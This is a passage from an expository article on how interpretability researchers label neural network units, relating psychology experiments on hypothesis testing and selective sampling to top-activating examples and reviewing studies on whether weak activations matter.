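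The preferred test also depends on which mistake matters more. Klayman and Ha contrast an employer anxious to avoid hiring incompetent people with a doctor anxious to avoid missing cases of an infectious disease. The employer should look for failures among the applicants judged competent, and the doctor for missed cases among the patients who tested negative. Someone using a unit labelled "deception" as an alarm would face a similar choice. Positive hypothesis tests would find deceptive texts that fail to set off the alarm, while positive target tests would find false alarms.

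The case against negative tests also depends on the tester picking inputs at random. Wason instead recommended taking a triple that conformed to the rule, changing it so that it no longer fits the guess, and checking whether it still conforms. For a unit that is active on "don't stop", a researcher could try "won't stop" or "don't go". Such inputs are far more likely than random ones to activate the unit even though they don't fit the label. Klayman and Ha argue more generally that a good tester looks for the cases most likely to prove the guess wrong, whether or not they fit it.

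### Choosing examples of a rare category

The rarity argument applies to finding a guess as well as testing one. *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination* (Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2014) draws on Navarro and Perfors (2011), who call a hypothesis sparse if it covers fewer than half of the things it could apply to. Among living species, "dogs" is sparse, but "organisms that use oxygen" is not. When the possible hypotheses are sparse, one known member rules out many of them, while one known non-member usually rules out few.

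Langsford and colleagues tested whether people take this into account. They showed participants 64 drawings of plankton that differed in colour, ring size and number of arms, with four levels of each. Participants knew whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the plankton were rich in a valuable substance. Before sorting the drawings, they could ask the program as often as they liked to point out a random rich one or a random poor one.

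In the 25% condition, the rich plankton all shared one extreme value of one feature, such as the largest rings. Someone who knew this would have six possible rules to consider, two for each feature. One rich example would narrow these to two on average, while one poor example would narrow them only to about 4.7, so asking for rich examples is the faster way to learn the rule.

Most of the 180 participants in the analysis asked for roughly equal numbers of rich and worthless plankton. Those with a preference tended to ask for the rarer kind, even when it was worthless. This tendency was significant only in games with high scores. Across all games, participants asked for rich plankton 52% of the time, so any general bias towards positive examples was small.

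This is a good argument for starting with active inputs, which are rare for most units. But the six plankton rules each cover 16 drawings, so no rule covers everything that another does. Labels often do, as "stop" covers every input that "don't stop" covers, and then even a very long list of active examples may rule out neither label.

### Changing how people test

Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) tried telling people to test outside their guesses in the 2-4-6 problem. Participants readily adopted a strategy of looking for disconfirmation, but it didn't make them more efficient at finding the rule. Introducing the idea later, once participants had formed a strong hypothesis, didn't help either. When the researchers taught people to consider several hypotheses at each step, performance got worse.

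Later results were mixed. In *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, participants told to disconfirm their guesses solved the problem significantly more often than the others. But the same kind of instruction did not help significantly in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses*, which used the broader rule "the three numbers must be different". Participants tried more triples that conflicted with their guesses, but they failed to get the evidence they needed. Only a triple with a repeated number breaks this rule, and few people would think to try one.

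Changing the question worked much better. In their fourth experiment, Tweney and colleagues asked participants to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. Increasing triples were DAX, and all others were MED. The feedback carried the same information as before, with "DAX" in place of "yes" and "MED" in place of "no". *Multiple Goal Facilitation in a Rule Discovery Task* (Skelton and Tweney, 2003) reports that 60% of participants gave the correct rule in their first announcement, compared with about 20% in the original task.

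Klayman and Ha note that participants in the DAX and MED version used even fewer negative tests than usual, so the improvement did not come from a greater willingness to disconfirm. The participants treated the two rules as separate hypotheses and tested each one positively. But anyone who expects a triple to be MED also expects it not to be DAX, so a positive test of one rule is also a negative test of the other. Tweney and colleagues suggest that participants could now use results that had previously looked like errors, because those results were evidence about the second rule.

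The new names seem to matter less than the second goal. Gale and Ball's *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task* (2006) found that people also did better with two rules when the labels were "fits" and "does not fit". Skelton and Tweney had already found a similar result with 30 people, whose success rate rose from 33% with one rule to 80% with two. But in another of their experiments, the success rate was between 71% and 88% in every group, including the one that had to find only the DAX rule but had heard of a third category. They suggest that just mentioning more categories may lead people to consider more possibilities.

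The choice of contrasting example also matters. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, review experiments in which participants received one example of each kind at the start. About 75% solved the problem when the MED example was 6, 4, 2, compared with about 34% when it was 9, 8, 1 and about 20% when it was 4, 4, 4. The triple 6, 4, 2 differs from 2, 4, 6 only in direction, which is what the rule depends on. Similarly, a labeller would learn more about a "don't stop" unit from "please stop" than from an unrelated recipe, though neither activates it.

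Branchini and colleagues then tested a prompt that leads people to find such contrasts for themselves. They divided 180 people into three groups of 60. The first group learned to list the properties of the starting triple, name the opposite of each and build new triples from the opposites. The second listed the properties but built new triples from the properties themselves, and the third had no training. Each person could announce up to three rules.

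In the group that used opposites, 78% found the rule, compared with 38% of those who only listed properties and 37% of those without training. So paying attention to the properties of 2, 4, 6 was not enough. People who used opposites tried fewer triples before each announcement than those without training, but they were more likely to try a descending triple and did so sooner.

The puzzle suits this prompt unusually well because the rule depends only on "ascending", which has an obvious opposite. Many labels describe properties without a clear opposite. For example, it is hard to name the opposite of a bibliographic reference, but a labeller could still vary parts of it, such as the date or the author's name.

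### Rule discovery by language models

Language models now write most labels, so how they test guesses matters too. In a standard labelling run, the model receives a fixed list of examples and doesn't choose which inputs to test. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) asked eight models to infer hidden rules from records of completed games, which the models likewise didn't choose. It found that reasoning step by step before answering can make a model worse at this. Other experiments let the model choose what to test, as a labelling system does when it can write its own inputs and read the unit's activation.

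*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's puzzle into a game about categories of words. The game gives a model three items and up to 20 turns to find the category that the game accepts. In one example, the items are a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a *Tarsius glis*. All three are vertebrates, but the answer is "animal". As in Wason's puzzle, the examples suggest a guess that is too narrow. Testing more vertebrates can't refute the guess "vertebrate", because the game accepts every animal.

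The 12 models in the study solved between 12% and 75% of 100 such games. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, used positive tests only 27% of the time. Models without a separate reasoning stage used them 66% to 82% of the time and solved at most 41% of the games. Across all 12, models that used more positive tests tended to solve fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78). Bertolazzi and colleagues call negative testing the primary driver of success, but a comparison between models can't fully separate the effect of test choice from that of general ability. They also designed the games to put positive tests at a disadvantage, so the result is little evidence about problems in which a guess is too broad.

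Poor guesses also contributed to failure. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about the words themselves, such as all the items starting with the same letter. Testing more items that don't fit the current guess will not help much if the tester keeps coming up with the wrong kind of hypothesis.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a version closer to the original, with three starting numbers that fit four different rules, only one of which was correct. They tested 11 set-ups, counting a model separately with its reasoning stage on and off. With ordinary instructions, success rates over 45 turns ranged from 6% to 73%. Every set-up tried more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that didn't. The ratio of non-fitting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and set-ups with higher ratios tended to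 succeed more often.

But comparing three Qwen3 models with and without their reasoning stage complicates this pattern. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller models also succeeded more often with reasoning, and their ratios fell too. Better guesses may have made up for the narrower tests. A model's guess also wasn't guaranteed to lie inside the correct rule, so a positive test could sometimes refute it.

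Jhaveri and colleagues also gave the models the two remedies that had worked for people. Among the six set-ups with a reasoning stage, average success rose from 42% with ordinary instructions to 55% with the prompt to think in opposites and 57% when the task was to find two rules, DAX and MED. Among the five without a reasoning stage, it rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt but fell to 13% with the two-rule task. The two-rule task seems to help only models that can work through its extra demands before they answer.

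Models can also be far too confident in their rules. David Louapre's 2026 benchmark for Hugging Face uses Eleusis, a card game in which the player must discover a secret rule for which cards are allowed. At each turn, the model plays a card, gives its best guess at the rule and reports its confidence. When models reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT 5.2 Pro was much better calibrated, but it took an average of 4.6 turns to commit to a rule after finding it. A labelling model's stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for testing its label.

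Similar weaknesses appear in more realistic research tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by research agents in eight domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the reasoning records and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. In a simulation described in MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), models send out batches of drones, see which ones return and try to improve the design. They can run as many experiments as their budget allows, but they rarely work out why some drones survive. The models in the rule-discovery games are no longer the newest, and current ones may do better, but many of the labels now in use come from even older models.

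One task in *Failing to Falsify* is especially similar to labelling a unit. A machine switches on when certain objects are placed on it, and the model must find out which objects matter and how they combine, for example whether any one of them starts the machine or all are needed together. The prompt to think in opposites raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning stage on, from 57% to 86%. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on records of number games played with that prompt. These models then did better on the machine task without the prompt, though not as well as models that received the prompt instead of the training.

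## What people conclude from examples chosen because they are positive

Labellers usually draw conclusions from samples they did not select. Psychologists have studied reasoning from such samples, but almost none of their participants were labelling network units. Most were students judging invented diseases or unfamiliar birds, and some were pigeons. People asked to label units have also found patterns in random sentences. Labellers may be prone to the mistakes seen in these experiments, but the experiments did not measure how often real labels contain them.

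### The "both present" cell

To find out whether two things go together, a researcher can sort cases into four cells, which psychologists call A to D. McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007), in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, give an example with 32 patients:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | A: 15 | B: 5 |
| Not treated | C: 9 | D: 3 |

Fifteen treated patients got better, which sounds like good evidence for the treatment. But 15 of the 20 treated patients recovered, and so did 9 of the 12 untreated ones, which is 75% in both groups. A common measure of the relationship is the difference between these two rates:

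Δp = A / (A + B) − C / (C + D)

It is 0 here, and calculating it takes all four cells.

For a unit, the rows show whether an input fits the label and the columns show whether the unit is active. In the invented "stop" corpus, A is 1,000, B is 9,000, C is 0 and D is 990,000, so Δp is 0.1. If every "stop" snippet activated the unit, Δp would be 1. A labeller who reads only active inputs sees only cells A and C. Once the labeller chooses a label that fits all the examples, every example is in A.

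People seem to give this cell too much weight even when they can see the others. In 1963, Smedslund gave adults without statistical training a pack of 100 cards, each showing a letter for a symptom and a letter for a diagnosis, and asked them whether symptom A was useful for diagnosing F. He concluded that, insofar as they reasoned statistically, they tended to rely only on the number of cards showing both A and F. In a second experiment, people could keep the data in front of them and did no better. McKenzie summarises later work in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* and reports that cell A usually affects judgements most and cell D least, with B and C in between.

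Beyth-Marom (1982), in *Perception of correlation reexamined*, thinks Smedslund's instructions were partly to blame, because asking whether A is useful for diagnosing F directs attention to the cards that show both. In another experiment, the instructions explained that complete control over rainfall means it rains whenever you seed the clouds and doesn't rain when you don't. People then used cells A and D, the two that the instructions had described. In a replication of Smedslund's main experiment published in 1998, people could distinguish data sets with equal numbers in cell A but different correlations. The strong conclusion that people look only at cell A is therefore doubtful.

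Beyth-Marom also asked 273 volunteers to choose which of five answers gave the meaning of "a strong relationship" between two things. Only about one in eight chose correctly. When the question was about a symptom and a disease, about a third chose one of the two narrowest answers, compared with under 6% when it was about skin colour (dark or light) and temperature (high or low). One of the narrow answers was that most animals with the disease have the symptom. A sample of active inputs can establish this kind of fact, and "active", like the disease, is a property that is either present or absent.

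McKenzie and Mikkelsen argue that the extra weight on cell A is often reasonable. Suppose two properties each occur in 10% of cases, and we want to know whether they have a correlation of 0.5 or none. Both will be present in 1% of cases if they are unrelated and in 5.5% if they are correlated. A case with both properties therefore favours a relationship by 5.5 to 1. A case with neither favours it by only 1.06 to 1, because such cases are common either way.

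In one experiment, 160 students first learned that a genotype and a personality trait were either both rare (10% of people) or both common (90%). They then chose whether a person with both or a person with neither was better evidence of a link. When both properties were rare, 16% chose the person with neither, compared with 39% when both were common. In a second experiment, about whether emotionally healthy pupils graduate, most participants preferred the pupil who was neither healthy nor a graduate, knowing that such pupils are rare.

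This defence covers part of what a labeller does. Under the same assumptions, among cases that have the second property, 55% will have the first if the two are correlated and 10% will if they are not. The ratio is still 5.5, so selecting active inputs does not weaken the evidence that a label has something to do with a unit, provided that the labeller knows roughly how common the labelled property is. But a case in cell B favours "no relationship" by 2 to 1, and a sample of active inputs contains no such cases.

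### Noticing what is missing

A unit's behaviour may also depend on something being absent. People and other animals find such rules harder to learn than rules about something being present, a difference psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Jenkins and Sainsbury described it in the 1960s. In their experiments, pigeons learned fairly easily that a lit key with a dot on it meant food and a plain one did not. When only the plain key meant food, they usually kept pecking at both.

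One explanation is that the birds follow whatever best predicts food. In the usual design, the key is dark and no food comes between trials, so the absence of a dot predicts food poorly. Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, removed the gaps between trials so that presence and absence predicted food equally well. The key was green throughout each session, and food was available either when a small white square appeared on it or when the square disappeared.

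The measure of learning was the share of pecks that a bird made during the food signal rather than during a comparable period without it. A share of 0.5 means no learning and 1 means perfect discrimination. When the signal took up a fifth of each session, all seven birds trained on the square's appearance had reached 0.9 by the fourth day, compared with one of the seven trained on its disappearance. The same difference showed up with tones, so it doesn't depend on giving the birds a target to peck. In another experiment, however, the effect reversed when the feature filled 7% of the display instead of 0.5%.

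Tufts University's *Concepts* describes a classroom exercise that produces a similar effect in students. On each trial, they see two three-digit numbers, such as 147 and 239, and have to pick the "correct" one. The vast majority work out the rule within ten trials when the correct number is always the one with a 4 in it, but almost nobody does within twenty when it is always the one without a 4. The page gives no exact counts.

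McKenzie points out that the effect can combine with positive testing. Someone who looks for the features a guess predicts, and who is more impressed by features that are present than by missing ones, will give too much weight to evidence for the guess.

Even a labeller who reasons perfectly can learn little about a rare exception from active snippets alone. Suppose a unit is active on "stop" unless "please" comes before it, and 2% of all "stop" snippets have "please" in that position. Twenty active snippets will all lack "please", but they would all lack it about 67% of the time even if "please" made no difference, so its absence is only weak evidence of the exception. A single inactive snippet with "please stop" would be much more useful.

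### The size principle

Positive examples can still give a good deal of evidence about where a concept ends. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 pictures of animals, 100 of which are dogs. Someone has either "dogs" or "animals" in mind and draws pictures at random from those that fit the concept. The first picture is a dog. Each dog picture had a 1/100 chance of being drawn if the concept is "dogs" and a 1/1,000 chance if it is "animals", so the picture favours "dogs" by ten to one.

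More generally, if |h| is the number of things that fit a hypothesis *h*, and *n* examples are independent random draws from them, the probability of those examples is

P(examples | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

if they all fit *h*, and 0 if any of them doesn't. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths call the resulting preference for narrow hypotheses the size principle. It grows quickly with the number of examples:

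| Dogs drawn in a row | Probability if "dogs" | Probability if "animals" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 100,000 |

Someone who starts out thinking "animals" is a hundred times as likely as "dogs" should be undecided after seeing two dogs and favour "dogs" by ten to one after three. The principle depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone picks pictures from the whole collection without regard to the concept and then says whether each one fits, a dog that fits is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it favours neither.

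In the "stop" example, active snippets could not show that the label was too broad because the test recorded only whether a snippet contained "stop". The other words in the snippets can provide evidence that it is. Suppose a tenth of all "stop" snippets have a negated verb before the word, and only these activate the unit. A labeller who looks at ten active examples may notice a negated verb in all of them. If the unit were active on every "stop", ten such examples in a row would occur only once in ten billion times. No active example can refute the label "stop", but the ten together make it very improbable. The labeller still has to think of the narrower label and know that most uses of "stop" have no negated verb before them.

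The variety of the examples matters too. Tenenbaum and Griffiths imagine a doctor who knows the hormone levels of three healthy patients and wants to know what other levels are healthy. Levels of 30, 50 and 60 span 30 points. A healthy range 10 points wider than that makes the data (30/40)³ = 0.42 times as probable as the narrowest range that fits. Levels of 58, 59 and 60 span 2 points, and the same extra 10 points make the data only (2/12)³ = 0.005 times as probable. Examples that cluster together are therefore strong evidence for a narrow concept, as long as they are random draws from it.

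### When the examples come from the top

The size principle can give a badly wrong answer when applied to top-activating examples, because they are not random draws from the inputs that activate a unit. Suppose a unit is active (above zero) on all 1,000 animal pictures in a collection, with activations between 6 and 10 for dogs and between 1 and 5 for other animals. The top five pictures will all be dogs. A labeller who treats them as random draws will favour "dogs" over "animals" by 100,000 to one, although the unit responds to all the animals.

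Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, offer a way to correct for selection. Their model still assumes random draws, but only from cases that the selection process allows through. The chance of drawing a particular example is then 1 divided by the number of cases that both fit the hypothesis and could have entered the sample. Suppose only the 100 highest activations can enter. All 100 will be dogs whether the unit responds only to dogs or responds to all animals but most strongly to dogs. The chance of drawing any one of them is 1/100 under both hypotheses, so the examples can't help the labeller choose between them, however many the labeller reads.

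Real units are unlikely to be so tidy. Suppose 50 of the 100 dogs and 9 of the 900 other animals exceed the cutoff. Dogs then make up 85% of the pictures above it, and five of those pictures drawn at random will all be dogs about 42% of the time. If the unit responded only to dogs, all five would always be dogs, so this result is a little over twice as likely for a dog-only unit as for this one. To be confident in the label, the labeller would need many more examples, or a few from lower in the range.

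A trait that the top examples share may therefore mark only the inputs that activate the unit strongly. If the strongest activations come from similar texts, the top examples also tend to vary less than the whole set of active inputs, and a labeller who follows the size principle will draw the boundary even more tightly. This fits EleutherAI's finding that labels written from the strongest examples were too narrow to cover the full range of activations. Such labels can also be too broad, as when a labeller overlooks the negated verb before "stop". If a unit's activation is about equally high on everything that activates it, its top examples are close to a random sample and the size principle works well.

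### Whether people allow for selection

People take some account of how a sample was chosen. Lawson and Kalish showed this in 2009 with a story about explorers who find robins with "plaxium blood" on an island. All 72 students in their first experiment saw the same 20 robins with this blood type. Some learned that the explorers had picked the animals because they were robins and then tested their blood, while others learned that the explorers had picked animals with plaxium blood, which turned out to be robins.

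The absence of other species is informative in the second case, because any animal with plaxium blood could have been in the sample, but not in the first, where no other species could have appeared. The students then estimated how many out of ten robins, pigeons, owls, ostriches, lizards and mice would have plaxium blood. Those who thought the explorers had selected by blood type gave lower estimates for owls. Their estimates for pigeons and ostriches were also lower, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons. Estimates for robins, lizards and mice did not differ between the groups.

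Hayes and colleagues found the same pattern in four further experiments, the first with 100 students. People who saw identical samples generalised less when they believed that the animals had been selected for having plaxium blood. As the model predicted, the size of this difference depended on how many animals people saw, how common the categories were and whether the sample included some animals without plaxium blood. Animals without it should matter more to people who think the explorers selected by species, because people who think the explorers selected for plaxium blood can already infer something from the species that are missing.

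Labelling from active inputs is like selecting by blood type, so these results suggest that labellers will lean towards narrow conclusions, and will be right to do so if the examples are a fair sample of the active inputs. But people don't apply the size principle reliably. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that they followed it more often, but still not consistently, when told explicitly that the examples came from the concept.

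The psychologist Klaus Fiedler and colleagues were more pessimistic, arguing that people who see a sample of patients with a disease will use it to estimate P(disease | symptom), although the sample gives an unbiased estimate only of P(symptom | disease). People don't correct for the selection and may not notice it. A labeller who mistakes a label's recall for its precision makes the same error. These results are compatible with those from the bird task, because the bird task only requires people to be more or less cautious about other species, whereas correcting for the selection in Fiedler's samples requires them to reverse a conditional probability.

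Other experiments also suggest that people correct only partly for missing cases. Hayes, Connor Desai and Kemp (2021), in *Censor Detection*, compared people's generalisations from incomplete samples with several models, including one that corrected fully for the missing cases and one that reproduced the sample. The generalisations best matched a model that averaged people's prior expectations with the data they had seen, although this model failed when they had seen very little. Enke, in *What You See Is All There Is*, used a task in which a computer shares every signal that agrees with a participant's first guess but withholds some that contradict it. Participants know this rule, so they could in principle work out that the missing signals all contradict their guess.

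What people conclude also depends on who they think chose the examples. They usually generalise more widely from varied examples, so a property shared by dogs and whales seems more likely to hold for all mammals than one shared by dogs and cats. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) found that this effect depends on people believing that a helpful person selected the examples. A helpful teacher conveying "animals" would include a bird and a fish, but a program that sorts by activation may return twenty dogs for the same concept. A labeller who reads that list as if a teacher had chosen it will take the lack of variety as a hint that the label should be "dogs".

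Telling labellers that every example is active may not be enough. In the bird experiments, an animal either had plaxium blood or did not, and participants only had to consider which animals could have entered the sample. A unit's activation varies in degree, so someone reading its top twenty examples also has to imagine what weaker examples might look like. Hayes, Banner and colleagues note that their model could be extended to cases where the chance of being observed varies by degrees, but their experiments tested only all-or-nothing exclusion.

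## Weak activations and whether they matter

Since 2023, several groups have sampled inputs that activate a unit only weakly, and they disagree about how much these examples matter. Whether weak activations mean the same thing as strong ones is a separate question from whether the network uses them.

Suppose a unit activates strongly on dogs and weakly on inputs with no clear pattern. The label "dogs" is still a good account of what the unit does if the weak activations have no effect on the rest of the network. If they do affect the output, the label leaves out part of the unit's behaviour, even if nobody can say what the weak activations mean.

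### Three ways to rank an activation

A weak activation is above zero but well below the unit's highest values. If the unit can also go negative, a negative activation is weak when it is below zero but well above the unit's lowest values. How weak an activation is depends on the scale. Researchers can use a percentile or a fraction of the maximum, as they do when deciding what counts as active. They can also use the share of the unit's total effect on the network's output, across all inputs, that comes from activations of a given strength.

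These scales can give different results. Suppose a unit is active (above zero) on 10,000 of a million tokens and takes only three positive values. The last two columns give each value's share of the unit's total effect under two assumptions.

| Activation | Tokens | Fraction of maximum | Effect proportional to activation | Effect proportional to its square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 7% | 24% |
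| 5 | 900 | 50% | 31% | 54% |
| 1 | 9,000 | 10% | 62% | 22% |

An activation of 1 is only a tenth of the maximum, but it is higher than the activation on 99% of tokens. There are so many of these weak activations that they produce most of the unit's total effect if the effect is proportional to the activation, but less than a quarter if it grows with the square of the activation. Either way, a labeller who reads the top 20 examples sees only activations of 10.

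### Meaning at lower activations

In the earliest of these studies, from 2023, Bricken and colleagues worked with a single-layer language model. They thought that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if researchers read only the top examples, so they divided each unit's range from zero to its maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One of the team then scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and autoencoder features without knowing which were which. The median feature interval scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Intervals with stronger activations also fitted a feature's overall interpretation better than those with weaker ones.

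One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. The share is 25% among tokens that barely activate it and 98% among tokens with activations above 5. Three-quarters of the weakest activations are therefore on other text, but a token that barely activates the feature is still about 190 times as likely as a random token to be Arabic script.

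Some apparent errors at low activations come from the test used to check the feature. Bricken and colleagues used a simple program to test a feature that responds to DNA sequences, and the two often disagreed when the feature was weakly active. In all but two of the disagreements they show, the text did indicate DNA. The program had missed sequences such as "TGG AGT" because of the space.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, labelled different activation ranges separately for units in ResNet18, an image network. An algorithm divided each unit's activations above zero into five ranges. For each range, it then looked for the combination of three concepts that best matched the parts of the images where the activation fell in that range.

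In the lowest range, 93% of units got a generic label such as "black or blue or grey". The proportion fell to 37% in the next range, 1% in the middle one and zero in the top two. The algorithm produced the same kind of label for untrained networks, so La Rosa and colleagues think it means the unit isn't picking out any specific concept. Some units became more specific as their activation rose. One responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly particular settings.

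La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, though they warn that such judgements are subjective. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found 31%. Looking at five ranges instead of one gives a unit more chances to count as polysemantic. If each range independently had a 31% chance of a mixed label, 84% of units would have at least one.

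For some units, "weak" isn't a very useful idea. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied the numbers that one layer of a language model passes to the next. These vary around an average, often with no natural "off" value. For each of four news topics, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a unit's activation on texts about that topic, and took the topic's range to be

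μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

One unit in Llama-3.2-3B was mainly associated with science and technology. Texts with activation values near the middle of that topic's range were about microchips. Those near the lower edge also touched on sport and world affairs, and those near the upper edge also touched on business. A labeller who read only the texts with the highest values could easily mistake it for a business unit.

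Haider and colleagues then tested whether these ranges affected the model's performance. They selected the 30% of units in a late layer with the highest activations on a topic. They set these units to zero either on every input or only when the activation fell within the topic's range. Both methods reduced accuracy on the topic by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points when they zeroed the units on every input and by 48 when they zeroed them only within the range. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with the first method and to 8.0 with the second.

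The equal damage to the chosen topic is expected, because the range covers about 99% of its activations. Zeroing fewer values would also usually do less harm to other topics, whatever the values meant. The 48-point loss on other topics suggests that the ranges overlap a great deal in this model. The separation was clearer in a version of GPT-2 trained to classify these topics, where the other topics lost 6 points instead of 16.

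*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) supports the suspicion from 2023. The study compared ordinary neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate what a layer does to its input. It measured how easily a judge could tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations. When the examples came from the full range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores. A neuron's weaker examples tended to form several groups, each of which made sense on its own.

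### How much of the effect comes from the top

A change in meaning matters more if the weak activations also affect what the network does. In 2024, Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, another image network. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded the effect on the network's accuracy and loss for each of 50,000 images. (Loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability.) They averaged the two effects to get the unit's impact *I* on each image *x*. The share of its total impact that comes from the top fraction β of images is then

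TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top β of images / Σ |I(x)| over all images

If all images mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The table gives the average over all units, and its last column shows the share of impact divided by the share of images.

| Images included | Number | Share of total impact | Impact per image, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 15 | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| Top 0.2% | 100 | 1.5% | 7.6 |
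| Top 2% | 1,000 | 10% | 5.1 |
| Top 10% | 5,000 | 31% | 3.1 |
| Top 50% | 25,000 | 77% | 1.5 |

Each of a unit's top 15 images has over eight times the impact of an average image, which is a good reason to look at them first. But together they account for only about 1/400 of the unit's impact, and one well-known labelling method for image networks uses exactly 15 images. Impact is more concentrated in later layers. The top tenth of images accounts for 12% of it in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers.

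Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. One such label begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. For units in the second-to-last layer, these labels' predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. But a label can predict activations moderately well and still miss most of the unit's effect on the network. On a scale where 0 means replacing a unit's activation with its average and 1 means reproducing its effect perfectly, the new labels scored only 0.07.

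The impact figures probably exaggerate the role of weaker inputs. The formula ignores the sign of each change, so small random effects on thousands of images add up instead of cancelling out.

Setting units to zero can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroed 12 neurons in a small language model while it answered questions about capital cities, which reduced the model's margin in favour of the answer by 27%. But giving the neurons the values they had on other questions barely changed the margin. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so the model seemed to depend on that constant level rather than on any information about the question. Zeroing a unit like this in ResNet-50 would affect the output for almost every image, whether or not the unit distinguished between them.

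La Rosa and colleagues also found that masking any one of their five activation ranges changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of the network's predictions. Masking the lowest range had the smallest effect, but it still changed nearly a tenth of the predictions, even though the activations in that range mostly had no readable meaning. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, about as many as masking a whole range.

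### The case for concentrating on strong activations

The best evidence that weak activations matter little comes from an experiment that removed them all at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model much newer than the image networks above. The model is a mixture of experts, so each layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them, which have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's average loss rose by only 2.9%.

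This is a more demanding test than removing one unit at a time. If a huge number of small effects added up to something important for ordinary text, removing them all should have done serious damage. Yavuz's result doesn't weaken this conclusion, because zeroing can overstate the importance of the information a unit carries and so would tend to exaggerate the damage.

Tigges and colleagues also studied individual neurons across many inputs and found that most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Most neurons had either a single computational role or one far more important than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic. Stronger activations had more influence on the model, and short descriptions predicted them more precisely. If this is right, a label based on strong activations describes most of what a neuron contributes, and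 the confusing mixture of weaker activations can often be ignored.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) similarly found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. A neuron can therefore have several meanings across a corpus and still contribute only one of them on a given token.

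Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong activations can account for most of a model's computation if their output is corrected. When they kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the model's predictions moved a long way from the originals, so the weak activations did have an effect. They then trained a fixed linear correction to the output of the remaining neurons. This made up for much of the difference and brought the predictions closer to the originals than those of a model that used a transcoder.

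In these experiments, "strong" covers far more activations than it does in most labelling. The activations above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd make up 6% of the total. In a corpus of three million tokens, about the size behind a typical Neuronpedia page, that is 180,000 activations for a neuron with a value on every token. A labeller who reads 20 of them sees one in 9,000. Evidence that the top few per cent matter most is a reason to sample widely within that range, and it doesn't show that the top 20 represent it.

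The ablation also ranks the activations of different neurons on the same token, whereas a labeller ranks one neuron's activations across tokens. An activation that is weak for its neuron can therefore still be among the 320 strongest on its token, and the ablation then keeps it.

### The same test on 23 models

Goodfire's 2.9% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and 17 were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token. The study fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

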